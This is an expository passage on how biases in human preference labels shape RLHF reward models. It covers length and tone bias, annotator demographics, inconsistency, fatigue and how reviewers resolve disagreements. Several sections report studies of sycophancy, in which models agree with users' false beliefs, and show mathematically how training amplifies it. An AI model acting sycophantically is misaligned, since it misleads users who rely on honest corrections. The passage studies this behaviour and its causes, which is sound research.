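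A guideline can also push annotators to favor hedged answers, as the InstructGPT instruction to reward humility may have done. Annotators who reward every hedge are using tone as a shortcut, just like those who reward every confident claim.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users when they are wrong. An annotator may choose a sycophantic answer because it seems kinder than a correction, or because the annotator shares the user's mistake.

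Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant:

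P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap split into one term per feature. It predicted 71.3% of choices in a separate sample, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

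A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so an answer that agreed with a user's false belief gained from the agreement but lost from being untrue. The estimate controls only for the listed features, as GPT-4 judged them.

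The same team ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that convincingly agreed with a user's misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so a wish to hear their own stated view confirmed cannot explain why they sometimes chose the persuasive false answer.

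The most recent evidence comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. The researchers applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from different models, and to Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries.

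The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

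Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference as weak, partly because many answers tied on agreement. Without the ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the example above, and 52% in Community Alignment. These are raw margins, so some of the agreeable answers may have won because they were better in other ways.

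The preference for agreement on valid factual claims is mostly good, since the agreeable answer there is usually right. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the data are right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement even when users are wrong.

Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that sycophancy would be stronger when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture, but it does not confirm it because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions. Some of the estimates may also be imprecise, since the researchers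 included any cell with more than 100 comparisons.

The data therefore don't show that people prefer flattery in every setting. Labels collected under one set of instructions may strongly favor answers that agree with the user, while labels collected under another may show almost no such preference.

### How a small lean changes the policy

A policy can favour a feature far more than its annotators did. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the longer one wins 60% of comparisons. The reward gap that fits these labels is log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. Since the ideal policy weights each answer by e^(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the drift penalty, the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one grow by a factor of

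e^(0.405/λ) = 1.5^(1/λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or 57.7.

| Drift penalty λ | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of long answers, starting at 50% | Share of long answers, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% | 86% |

When λ is 1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the trained policy produces them in the same proportion as the labels favor them. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates that proportion. The WebGPT labels favor the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but if length alone caused that preference, training at λ = 0.1 would raise the share of long answers from 50% to 91%.

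A large enough difference in quality can outweigh the bias. If a short answer would win 70% of comparisons against a worse answer of equal length, its advantage is 0.85, so it still scores higher when the worse answer gains 0.405 from being longer. If it would win only 55%, its advantage is 0.20 and the longer answer scores higher. A bias towards length or confidence therefore does the most harm where annotators rarely notice the difference in quality, as with the factual errors that crowdworkers missed.

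When Singhal and colleagues raised the penalty weight λ from 0.04 to 0.12, the average WebGPT answer after training fell from 230 tokens to 120. On the other two datasets, length hardly changed.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

The example has only two answers, but a language model can write many different answers that endorse a user's false belief and many that correct it. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula for this case. Let a be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse the belief. Let M(endorse) be the average of e^(r/λ) over those answers, M(correct) the average over the correcting answers, and M(all) the average over both. Training changes the share of endorsing answers by

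a × (1 − a) × (M(endorse) − M(correct)) / M(all)

Training therefore amplifies sycophancy exactly when M(endorse) is larger than M(correct). The same formula applies to the two-answer example, with the long answer in place of the endorsing one. If the short answer scores 0, the averages are 57.7 for the long answer, 1 for the short answer and 29.3 overall, and a is 0.5. The change is 0.25 × 56.7 / 29.3 = 0.48, so the long answer's share rises from 50% to 98%.

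The factor a × (1 − a) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect is small for a confident starting model. This is true if the model practically never endorses the user's belief or the training pressure is modest. But with a reward gap of 0.405 and λ = 0.1, a model that starts out endorsing the belief 1% of the time would end up endorsing it 37% of the time.

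The team's earlier result, which links the average log-odds in the labels to the average reward gap, predicts the direction of the change only when the drift penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of endorsing answers score 0 and 5% score 2, for an average of 0.1. If the starting model writes the two kinds equally often, training with a penalty of λ = 1 reduces the share of endorsing answers to 33%. Training with λ = 0.1 increases it to 99.9%, because the policy then mostly gives the endorsing answers that score 2. A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still produce a sycophantic policy.

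The formula assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, so Shapira and colleagues tested its prediction another way. They divided prompts by whether a reward model gave higher average scores to endorsing answers or to correcting ones. For each prompt, they generated N answers and kept the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N sampling. Increasing N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where endorsing answers scored higher on average, and less sycophantic on the others.

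A reward model that favours correcting users on most prompts and endorsing their mistakes on the rest can push behaviour in either direction, depending on the prompts and the training method. This may help to explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues obtained with the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. Best-of-N sampling with this model reduced some forms of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistake, but that form increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so biased rewards cannot be its only cause.

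Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the policy more sycophantic than the starting model, but they do not train a policy with it. Using the penalty would require a reliable way to detect both the user's mistake and the answer's agreement with it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors.

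### Legitimate preferences and misleading cues

One objection to calling these preferences biases is that some readers do want longer or warmer answers. A beginner may need three paragraphs where an expert needs one sentence, and someone in distress may reasonably prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one. If RLHF is meant to capture what people want, removing every effect of length and tone would also remove some genuine preferences.

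One way to tell whether a feature has misled annotators or they simply like it is to check whether it changes their judgement of something else, such as accuracy. Tone doesn't affect whether a statement is true, so if crowdworkers report fewer factual errors in assertive answers than in less assertive ones that contain no more errors, the tone has misled them, whatever style they prefer. If a crowdworker finds both versions equally accurate and still prefers the confident one, that is a preference about style.

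Researchers can also give annotators the missing information and ask them to choose again. Suppose an annotator prefers a long answer, and a reviewer points out that its second half repeats the first and that one claim is false. If the annotator switches, they had treated length as a sign of quality. If they keep their original choice, perhaps because the repetition helps a beginner, the preference looks genuine. This test works only if the reviewer can find the faults and the annotator doesn't change the label just to please the reviewer.

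For agreement, a further check is whether the user's claim is valid. A preference for agreeing with users needs correcting only when the users are wrong, so the breakdown by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which separates valid from invalid claims, is more useful than a single figure for all agreement. But their grader has to decide which claims are valid, and it can make the same mistakes as the people who check it.

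The evidence from balancing the training data is less certain. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the Stack Exchange data, the policy then wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and AI judges preferred them 57% of the time. Much of the extra length seems to have been unnecessary, at least to those judges. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. That could mean length carried useful information, or that the model had learned little except the length bias.

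Warmth is harder to test because it is difficult to change without changing the content. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that standard measures of sentiment may give similar scores to a restrained, supportive reply and to one that immediately validates whatever the user says. Rewarding warmth can also make a model agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with criteria that suppressed those values. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

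None of these methods settles ambiguous cases. If a user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right, one annotator may prefer an answer that is loyal to the user and another may prefer one that challenges them. There may be no fact that would change either annotator's mind, and calling the majority's choice a bias would only replace one opinion with another.

Amplification creates a problem even when the preference is legitimate. If 60% of readers want the longer answer and 40% want the shorter one, the ideal policy at λ = 0.1, starting from an even split, writes the longer one 98% of the time. The labels accurately record what people want, but 40% of readers would almost never get the answer they prefer.

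## Label biases that come from who labels and how they work

When readers want different answers, the labels depend on which readers a company hires as annotators. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 30% in another prefer a condolence message that mentions faith. If both countries have equally many users, 55% of users prefer that message, and a reward model fitted to their preferences scores it 0.20 higher than a message that leaves faith out. If nine in ten annotators come from the second country, annotators choose it in only 35% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it 0.62 lower. The policy then learns to leave faith out, even though every annotator judged carefully and honestly.

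One annotator's choices can also change with the wording of a prompt, the order of the answers or the strain of the work.

### Differences between countries and groups

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of AI answers to detailed profiles of the raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models on topics they chose themselves. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer because they wanted the participants' own views.

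The ranking of the models changed with the region. Compared with their overall ranks, a small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places in the United States. Regional taste is hard to separate from other causes of these shifts. Participants chose their own prompts, so a model might do badly in one region because people there asked about subjects it handles poorly. Random samples of 100 people also gave noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. But participants still disagreed when their prompts were almost the same, as in a cluster about whether God exists from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

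Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper behind the Community Alignment dataset. They showed everyone the same 20 everyday prompts, so that differences in topic could not explain differences in preference. For each prompt, people picked one of four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to express different values. Some contrasted religious and traditional values with secular ones, and others economic and physical security with individual autonomy. In all five countries, preferences varied widely around a balanced middle, with a substantial share of people on each side of both contrasts. A person's country therefore only weakly predicts which answer they will choose.

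### How much group membership explains

The share of variation that comes from the annotators depends heavily on what they are judging. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), which analysed people's labels of tweets as sexist or not, differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. The annotators' demographics accounted for at most the other 8%, which also includes all the unexplained error.

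The results were very different when people compared pairs of stories written by AI models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) covers 18 combinations of two models and a quality such as engagement. In 12 of them, choices varied more between annotators than between pairs of stories. Tweets range from harmless to abusive, but two competent models may write stories of similar quality, so personal taste can affect the choice more. Many preference pairs are probably more like the stories than the tweets, especially when both answers come from the same model. But the story result concerns differences between individual annotators, and their nationality or age may explain very little of those differences.

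A small share of the variance can still reflect a large difference for a small group. In the tweet data, annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the comparison group's odds of labeling a tweet sexist. If the comparison group applied the label half the time, annotators from Africa would apply it about 6% of the time. If few annotators come from Africa, even this difference adds little to the total variance and would barely affect a reward model trained on everyone's labels.

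Looking at traits one at a time may also be a mistake. *PluriHarms* (2026), which collected ratings of how harmful prompts are, found that demographic and psychological traits affected the ratings mainly in combination. If religious belief raised harm ratings among older people and lowered them among younger ones, its average effect could be zero. A company that balanced its workforce by religion and by age separately could still get the combinations wrong.

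### Wider recruitment and reweighting

Kirk and colleagues provide some evidence that recruiting more widely helps correct for an unrepresentative workforce. Using their representative samples from the United States and Britain, they simulated panels of annotators that each chose one model for everybody, then checked how much other groups liked the chosen model. Small panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average. Panels drawn from a single group tended to leave people outside that group worse off, and a panel of American men served the whole American sample worse than a mixed panel did.

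Average satisfaction can hide which groups are served worse. A simulated panel of 100 white Americans seemed to serve the population as a whole better than a representative panel of 100, but it served non-white people worse. Better recruitment also would not produce one answer that suits everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others. The panels chose among finished models, so the experiment does not show how much wider recruitment improves a reward model.

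Recruiting a wider range of annotators achieves little if the answers they choose from are all alike. An annotator who wants a religious condolence cannot show that preference when all four answers are secular. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. For answers that emphasise security, the figure rose from 30% to 53%. Standard training methods then learned all four kinds of preference better from the diverse answers than from PRISM's original ones, even though PRISM had drawn on 21 models. An AI judge classified the values in the answers and matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time.

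A company that already has its labels can reweight them so that each group counts in proportion to its share of users. In the condolence example, each label from the under-represented country would get a weight of 5 and each label from the other country a weight of 0.56, which would return the weighted share favouring the religious message to 55%. Reweighting reduces precision because a few people's labels carry half the weight. A thousand labels weighted this way provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also requires a record of who gave each label, and it cannot restore the views of a group that gave none.

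### The same person, asked twice

Both remedies assume that each annotator has a stable preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that many annotators do not have one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer the same question differently a few months later.

The team looked for such changes in PRISM and PluriHarms. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They paired prompts that the same annotator had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called two ratings inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in annotators'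 scores. For PluriHarms, they also read the matched prompts and judged whether each pair asked for the same thing.

| Comparison | Ratings counted as inconsistent | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, similar prompts, at least 15 points apart | 136 of 683 pairs | 20% |
| PluriHarms, similar prompts, at least 15 points apart | 240 of 673 pairs | 36% |
| PluriHarms, prompts judged equivalent, more than 30 points apart | 47 of 281 pairs | 17% |
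| PluriHarms, prompts judged different, more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction | 31 of 392 pairs | 8% |

The larger figures rely on similar prompts that are often not similar enough to support them. The 673 pairs of PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged four of those to differ in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, while its match asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. An annotator who scores the second prompt 20 points higher may have noticed a real difference. In PRISM, pairs were matched by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same answer. In the other 71, the annotator may have preferred one answer.

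The strictest comparison left 44 cases in which a participant gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One participant scored a model's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team attributed 25 of these cases to people having no real preference and 14 to people forming one on the spot. Since the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, these numbers don't measure how common either problem is.

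Some of the 44 may have a more innocent explanation. PRISM participants saw up to four answers at once, so the same reply could look better beside poor answers than beside good ones. A change in score also doesn't always change the preference label. Someone who scores two answers 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Friday still prefers the same one.

The prompts judged equivalent provide better evidence that wording matters. Two of them were questions about how to manipulate a nuclear reactor's boron controls while defeating its safety systems. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0, and the averages across annotators were 80 and 65. Random carelessness would have lowered some scores and raised others, so the 15-point difference in averages suggests that the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction. The equivalence is still debatable, because the first prompt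 referred to rapidly increasing reactivity and the second to maximising power output, which may sound less like sabotage.

### Noise or a viewpoint

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. These figures rest on a different measure from the matched prompts. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five ratings, the researchers calculated

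inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of that annotator's ratings drawn at random

They then split annotators at the median for consistency. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by less than that, about 6.6 points if both halves supplied equally many ratings.

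To see how majority labels changed, the team repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, 17 prompts changed label when the team drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 did when it drew only from the less consistent half. The paper does not explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts. It also does not compare these results with those from randomly chosen halves, which would show how many prompts near the threshold change label by chance.

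The measure can rate annotators as inconsistent because they distinguish between prompts. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, in order of invasiveness, and another scores the same prompts 90, 95, 100, 95 and 100. The variances are 1,000 and 17.5. If random sets of either annotator's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first annotator's inconsistency is 1 and the second's is 0.02. The researchers interpret a value of 1 as weak or absent preferences, but the first annotator may have judged every prompt with care. The second annotator's average is also high, and scores near 100 cannot vary much, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the way the measure works.

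Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who moves the slider at random averages about 50, which looks lenient wherever careful annotators average 75. So the less consistent half may include people who are careless, who have a more permissive view of harm, or who judge case by case. Demographic and psychological traits did not usefully predict who was inconsistent, so the filter is less likely to remove one demographic group. But it could still remove people with a permissive view of harm, since that view can exist in every group.

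Repeating items could help distinguish these people. If an annotator scores a prompt 20 in March and 20 again in April, the low score is a stable view, and discarding it would change whose values the reward model learns. If the scores are 20 and 80, the low score is mostly noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, enough to give each person at least 15 to 20 repeats, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

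Even 20 repeats identify only the least consistent annotators. If annotators choose between two options and must match their earlier answers on at least 14 of 20 repeats, about 6% of those who choose at random would pass, and about 9% of those who repeat their choice 80% of the time would fail. Repeats also can't identify an annotator who misunderstands "helpful" in the same way every time. The team acknowledges that it is an open question whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

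### Order, time pressure and fatigue

Annotators may favour an answer because of its place on the screen. Suppose 70% would choose answer A on its merits, but whichever answer appears first gains 10 percentage points. A then wins 80% of comparisons when shown first and 60% when shown second. If the new version of a model always supplies the first answer, its style gets an undeserved advantage, and a reward model can learn to favour that style.

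Randomising the order brings A's share back to 70%, as long as being shown first helps both answers equally. This holds whatever the reason people favour the first position. The remaining position effect is noise. To measure the effect, a project can show some pairs to the same annotator in both orders and count how often the annotator picks the answer shown first both times.

The order of tasks can also affect labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points to earlier findings that question order affects survey respondents and that people who classify texts change their standards over time. Neither finding comes from preference labelling, where the effects may be larger or smaller. If annotators label medical prompts in the morning and poems in the afternoon, a drop in care during the day would look like a difference between medicine and poetry. Shuffling the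 tasks separates the two, and fatigue then shows up as a difference between early and late labels on comparable prompts.

Shuffling does not reduce fatigue, so workload also needs limits. PRISM told models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to tire participants less, but did not compare this with longer answers. A vendor could check whether shorter sessions would help by placing test comparisons at random points in the day. If accuracy falls steadily after the second hour, a two-hour limit would remove the worst labels.

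Time pressure gives annotators a reason to rely on length or tone instead of checking facts. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic time allowances, reviews of unusually fast work, and pay that does not penalize careful work. These recommendations are sensible, but their experiments did not vary annotators' time limits. A direct test would randomly assign annotators a tight or generous time limit on the same pairs, then compare how often each group chose a long answer with a factual error.

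### Distress as a hypothesis

Strain may change what annotators want from an answer, as well as how carefully they read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under sustained distress come to prefer answers that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. A reward model could learn this preference, and a chatbot trained with it could then comfort people in crisis but be slow to direct them to help.

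Content moderators and safety labellers have worked under conditions associated with psychological strain, including repeated exposure to violent material, high quotas and little support. Preference annotators might bring such strain from other assignments, or develop it while comparing answers about abuse or suicide, but there is little direct evidence of either.

The most direct of their five predictions is that annotators should favor validating answers more as their exposure to disturbing content increases. Testing this would require vendors' records of which content each annotator saw and when. Labels that stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines, would count against the hypothesis.

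Outsiders can examine only the finished models. The audit plan uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and situations on the border between emotional support and refusal. For each model, auditors would collect at least five answers per prompt and measure features such as

validation-to-redirection ratio = (validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

An answer with four validating sentences and no practical suggestion has a ratio of 5, and one with two of each has a ratio of 1. If the hypothesis is right, ratios should be high on prompts about distress and ordinary on neutral prompts. However, a company may have deliberately made its chatbot warm towards people in distress, so a high ratio would not show that strained annotators caused it.

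The planned pilot has the same limit because it would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model whose preference labels came from GPT-4o, not people. It can show whether the measurements are reliable, but it cannot detect the effect of human annotators' distress.

### Why agreement checks would miss a shared state

Suppose a bereaved user asks for advice, and answer A only validates the user's feelings while answer B combines sympathy with practical suggestions. If 40% of rested annotators and 70% of strained annotators choose A, two rested annotators will agree on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of such comparisons, and two strained annotators will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Strain reverses the majority preference but raises the agreement rate, so a project manager who tracked only agreement would conclude that the labels had improved.

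Testing the reward model on held-out labels from the same project would not reveal the shift either. If strained annotators supplied those labels too, a model that prefers A would match 70% of them and a model that prefers B only 30%. Asking an annotator to label the same item twice would also fail to reveal it if the annotator is equally strained both times. To detect the shift, a project would have to compare labels made under different conditions, such as before and after leave, or have rested people at another vendor judge the same pairs.

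Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing content, besides being ethically justified, may make labels more reliable, but they do not test this. Deliberately distressing annotators in an experiment could harm them. A vendor could instead randomly give some annotators more breaks and fewer disturbing prompts, then have everyone judge the same pairs.

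If a project has recorded workloads and exposure, it can also give less weight to labels made under strain. When strained annotators supply half the labels, A wins 55% of the time, and excluding their labels returns that rate to 40%. This correction assumes that rested annotators judge better, which is disputable for an answer to a grieving user, because a distressed annotator may know better what that user can bear to read.

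## What reviewers do when annotators disagree

When annotators disagree, a reviewer has to work out whether somebody made a mistake or people want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the causes in *Diverging Preferences*, using the individual labels behind two public datasets that had previously included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. HelpSteer2 has separate scores for each answer, so the researchers counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They also restored the pairs that HelpSteer2's makers had removed for high disagreement.

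A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs met this definition. But a single dissenting label is enough to meet it, and that label can be a careless error. If four annotators judge clear-cut pairs and each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will split on 34% of the pairs. A stricter count includes only pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. That leaves 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

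### What annotators disagree about

The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement in four groups: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. The table shows the main causes. The shares total more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
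| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement, so many annotators wanted the shorter answer even though the average preference was for longer ones. Errors played a part in only 14% to 24% of cases, so better fact-checking would not resolve most of the disagreement.

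These causes are the researchers' own judgements. When three of them labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was just under 0.6. They may also have attributed some disagreements to length when an annotator had noticed a false claim.

### How ordinary reward models score divided pairs

A reward model that captured these disagreements would give the two answers similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and found that the models scored divided pairs much like unanimous ones. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, the average gap between two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on the strongly divided ones.

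The researchers then tested whether a small gap could at least serve as a warning of disagreement. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, possibly because divisive answers often differ in obvious ways, such as length or refusal, and a model that has learned to reward one side of that difference will produce a large gap.

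On ambiguous cases, these reward models favor one answer too strongly. A policy trained on their scores gets nearly as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A reviewer can correct a mistake, add context to a vague prompt or ask for a new rule when the guideline doesn't cover the case. The reviewer can't correct a difference in taste or values, and can only record it or apply a policy that somebody with authority has chosen.

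Applying the wrong remedy wastes effort and can make matters worse. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, asked people to rate the toxicity of online comments using a tool that separately measured how unsure each person was and how much people's ratings differed. The researchers added context to comments with high individual uncertainty, and had a new group discuss those with high disagreement and write guidelines.

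Context reduced individual uncertainty by 25.7% among the 10% of comments with the most uncertainty, and the new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the 10% with the most disagreement. But adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.5%, perhaps because annotators who had been unsure could now take sides. In a simulation, choosing the remedy comment by comment reduced both uncertainty and disagreement for the comments that received one. The improvement was not statistically significant when the researchers included the comments that needed no remedy.

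Reviewers can easily mistake disagreement about what a criterion means for a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Repeated items can't reveal these different readings, so a reviewer has to ask annotators what they thought they were judging.

### One borderline request under four diagnoses

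In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks what concepts the chatbot would include in a video game where the goal is to overthrow the US government. One answer is a refusal, and the other takes up the idea enthusiastically. Suppose five annotators judge this pair and three prefer the answer that complies.

The reviewer first looks for a mistake. Perhaps the two dissenters skimmed past the words "video game" and thought the user was planning a coup. If they change their minds on a second reading, the label becomes 5–0. But the majority could also have made the mistake. If the enthusiastic answer includes a workable method for disabling a real power grid, and three annotators missed it, the reviewer should choose the refusal even though it got fewer votes.

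If nobody misread anything, the prompt may be too vague. Some annotators may have pictured a designer who needs a plot, while others pictured someone using the game as cover for a realistic plan. If the conversation has earlier turns that might settle this, the reviewer adds them and sends the pair back. If it doesn't, the best answer may be missing from the pair. The reviewer can then request a third answer that either asks what kind of game the user has in mind or keeps to plainly fictional mechanics, and have annotators compare it with the other two.

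When annotators disagree because the guideline doesn't cover a case, the reviewer should ask whoever owns the guideline for a rule. Suppose the guideline tells annotators to prefer responses that refuse to help with political violence but doesn't mention fiction, and they disagree over a thriller writer's request. If the reviewer rules only on this pair, annotators will disagree again over the next similar request. The new rule might allow fictional violence unless the answer would help someone carry out real violence. Annotators then relabel this pair and earlier ones like it.

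All five annotators may also have understood the request and disagreed only because two of them think a chatbot shouldn't play along with overthrowing a government. If the rules permit either answer, the reviewer has nothing to correct and should record the 3–2 split as a difference in values. If the company wants a single answer, it can choose one, but it should record the choice as its own policy and not count the two dissenting votes as errors.

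### Training on a 3–2 split

A developer who leaves the annotators' disagreement unresolved still has to decide how to handle the pair of answers in training. Discarding the pair is the simplest option, but the reward model will have to score answers to similar requests later.

Training on the majority label treats a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer the complying answer on each of many pairs, and five annotators judge each pair. The majority will favour compliance on 68% of the pairs, so fitting the majority labels gives a reward gap of 0.77, whereas the underlying 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.405. Hiring more annotators per pair increases this distortion, because the majority then favours compliance on even more of the pairs.

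The developer could instead call the pair a tie, which pulls the reward gap towards zero. Annotators can also report ties themselves, and statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry formula to predict them. In one extension described in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), if g is the reward gap,

P(A wins) = σ(g − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant α sets how readily people call ties. With α = 1, they do so 46% of the time when the answers score equally and 10% of the time when the gap is 3.

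A tie label fits when people are indifferent between two answers. In the video game example nobody was indifferent, so labelling the pair a tie would hide the conflict. Annotators also apply the option differently. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, notes that it is hard to standardise the threshold for calling two items equal. The evidence for tie-aware training is also incomplete, because the experiments in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) used no ties labelled by people.

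A soft label keeps the proportions by giving the pair a target of 0.6. Its loss is

loss = −0.6 × log σ(g) − 0.4 × log σ(−g)

which is lowest at a gap of 0.405. Training on the five votes as separate labels gives the same result.

However, five votes are weak evidence that the true proportion is 60%. An evenly divided public would produce a 3–2 split in favour of compliance 31% of the time, and a public that favoured it 80 to 20 would do so 20% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that, with only a few votes per item, an image classifier learned better from individual votes shown in turn than from a fixed proportion. With full sets of votes, the two methods performed equally well. They did not train a reward model, so the advantage may not carry over.

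The choice of label can change the policy greatly or hardly at all. The table assumes that the starting model writes both answers equally often and that training reaches the ideal policy with a weak drift penalty (λ = 0.1).

| Treatment of pairs on which people split 60–40 | Reward gap | Share of complying answers after training |
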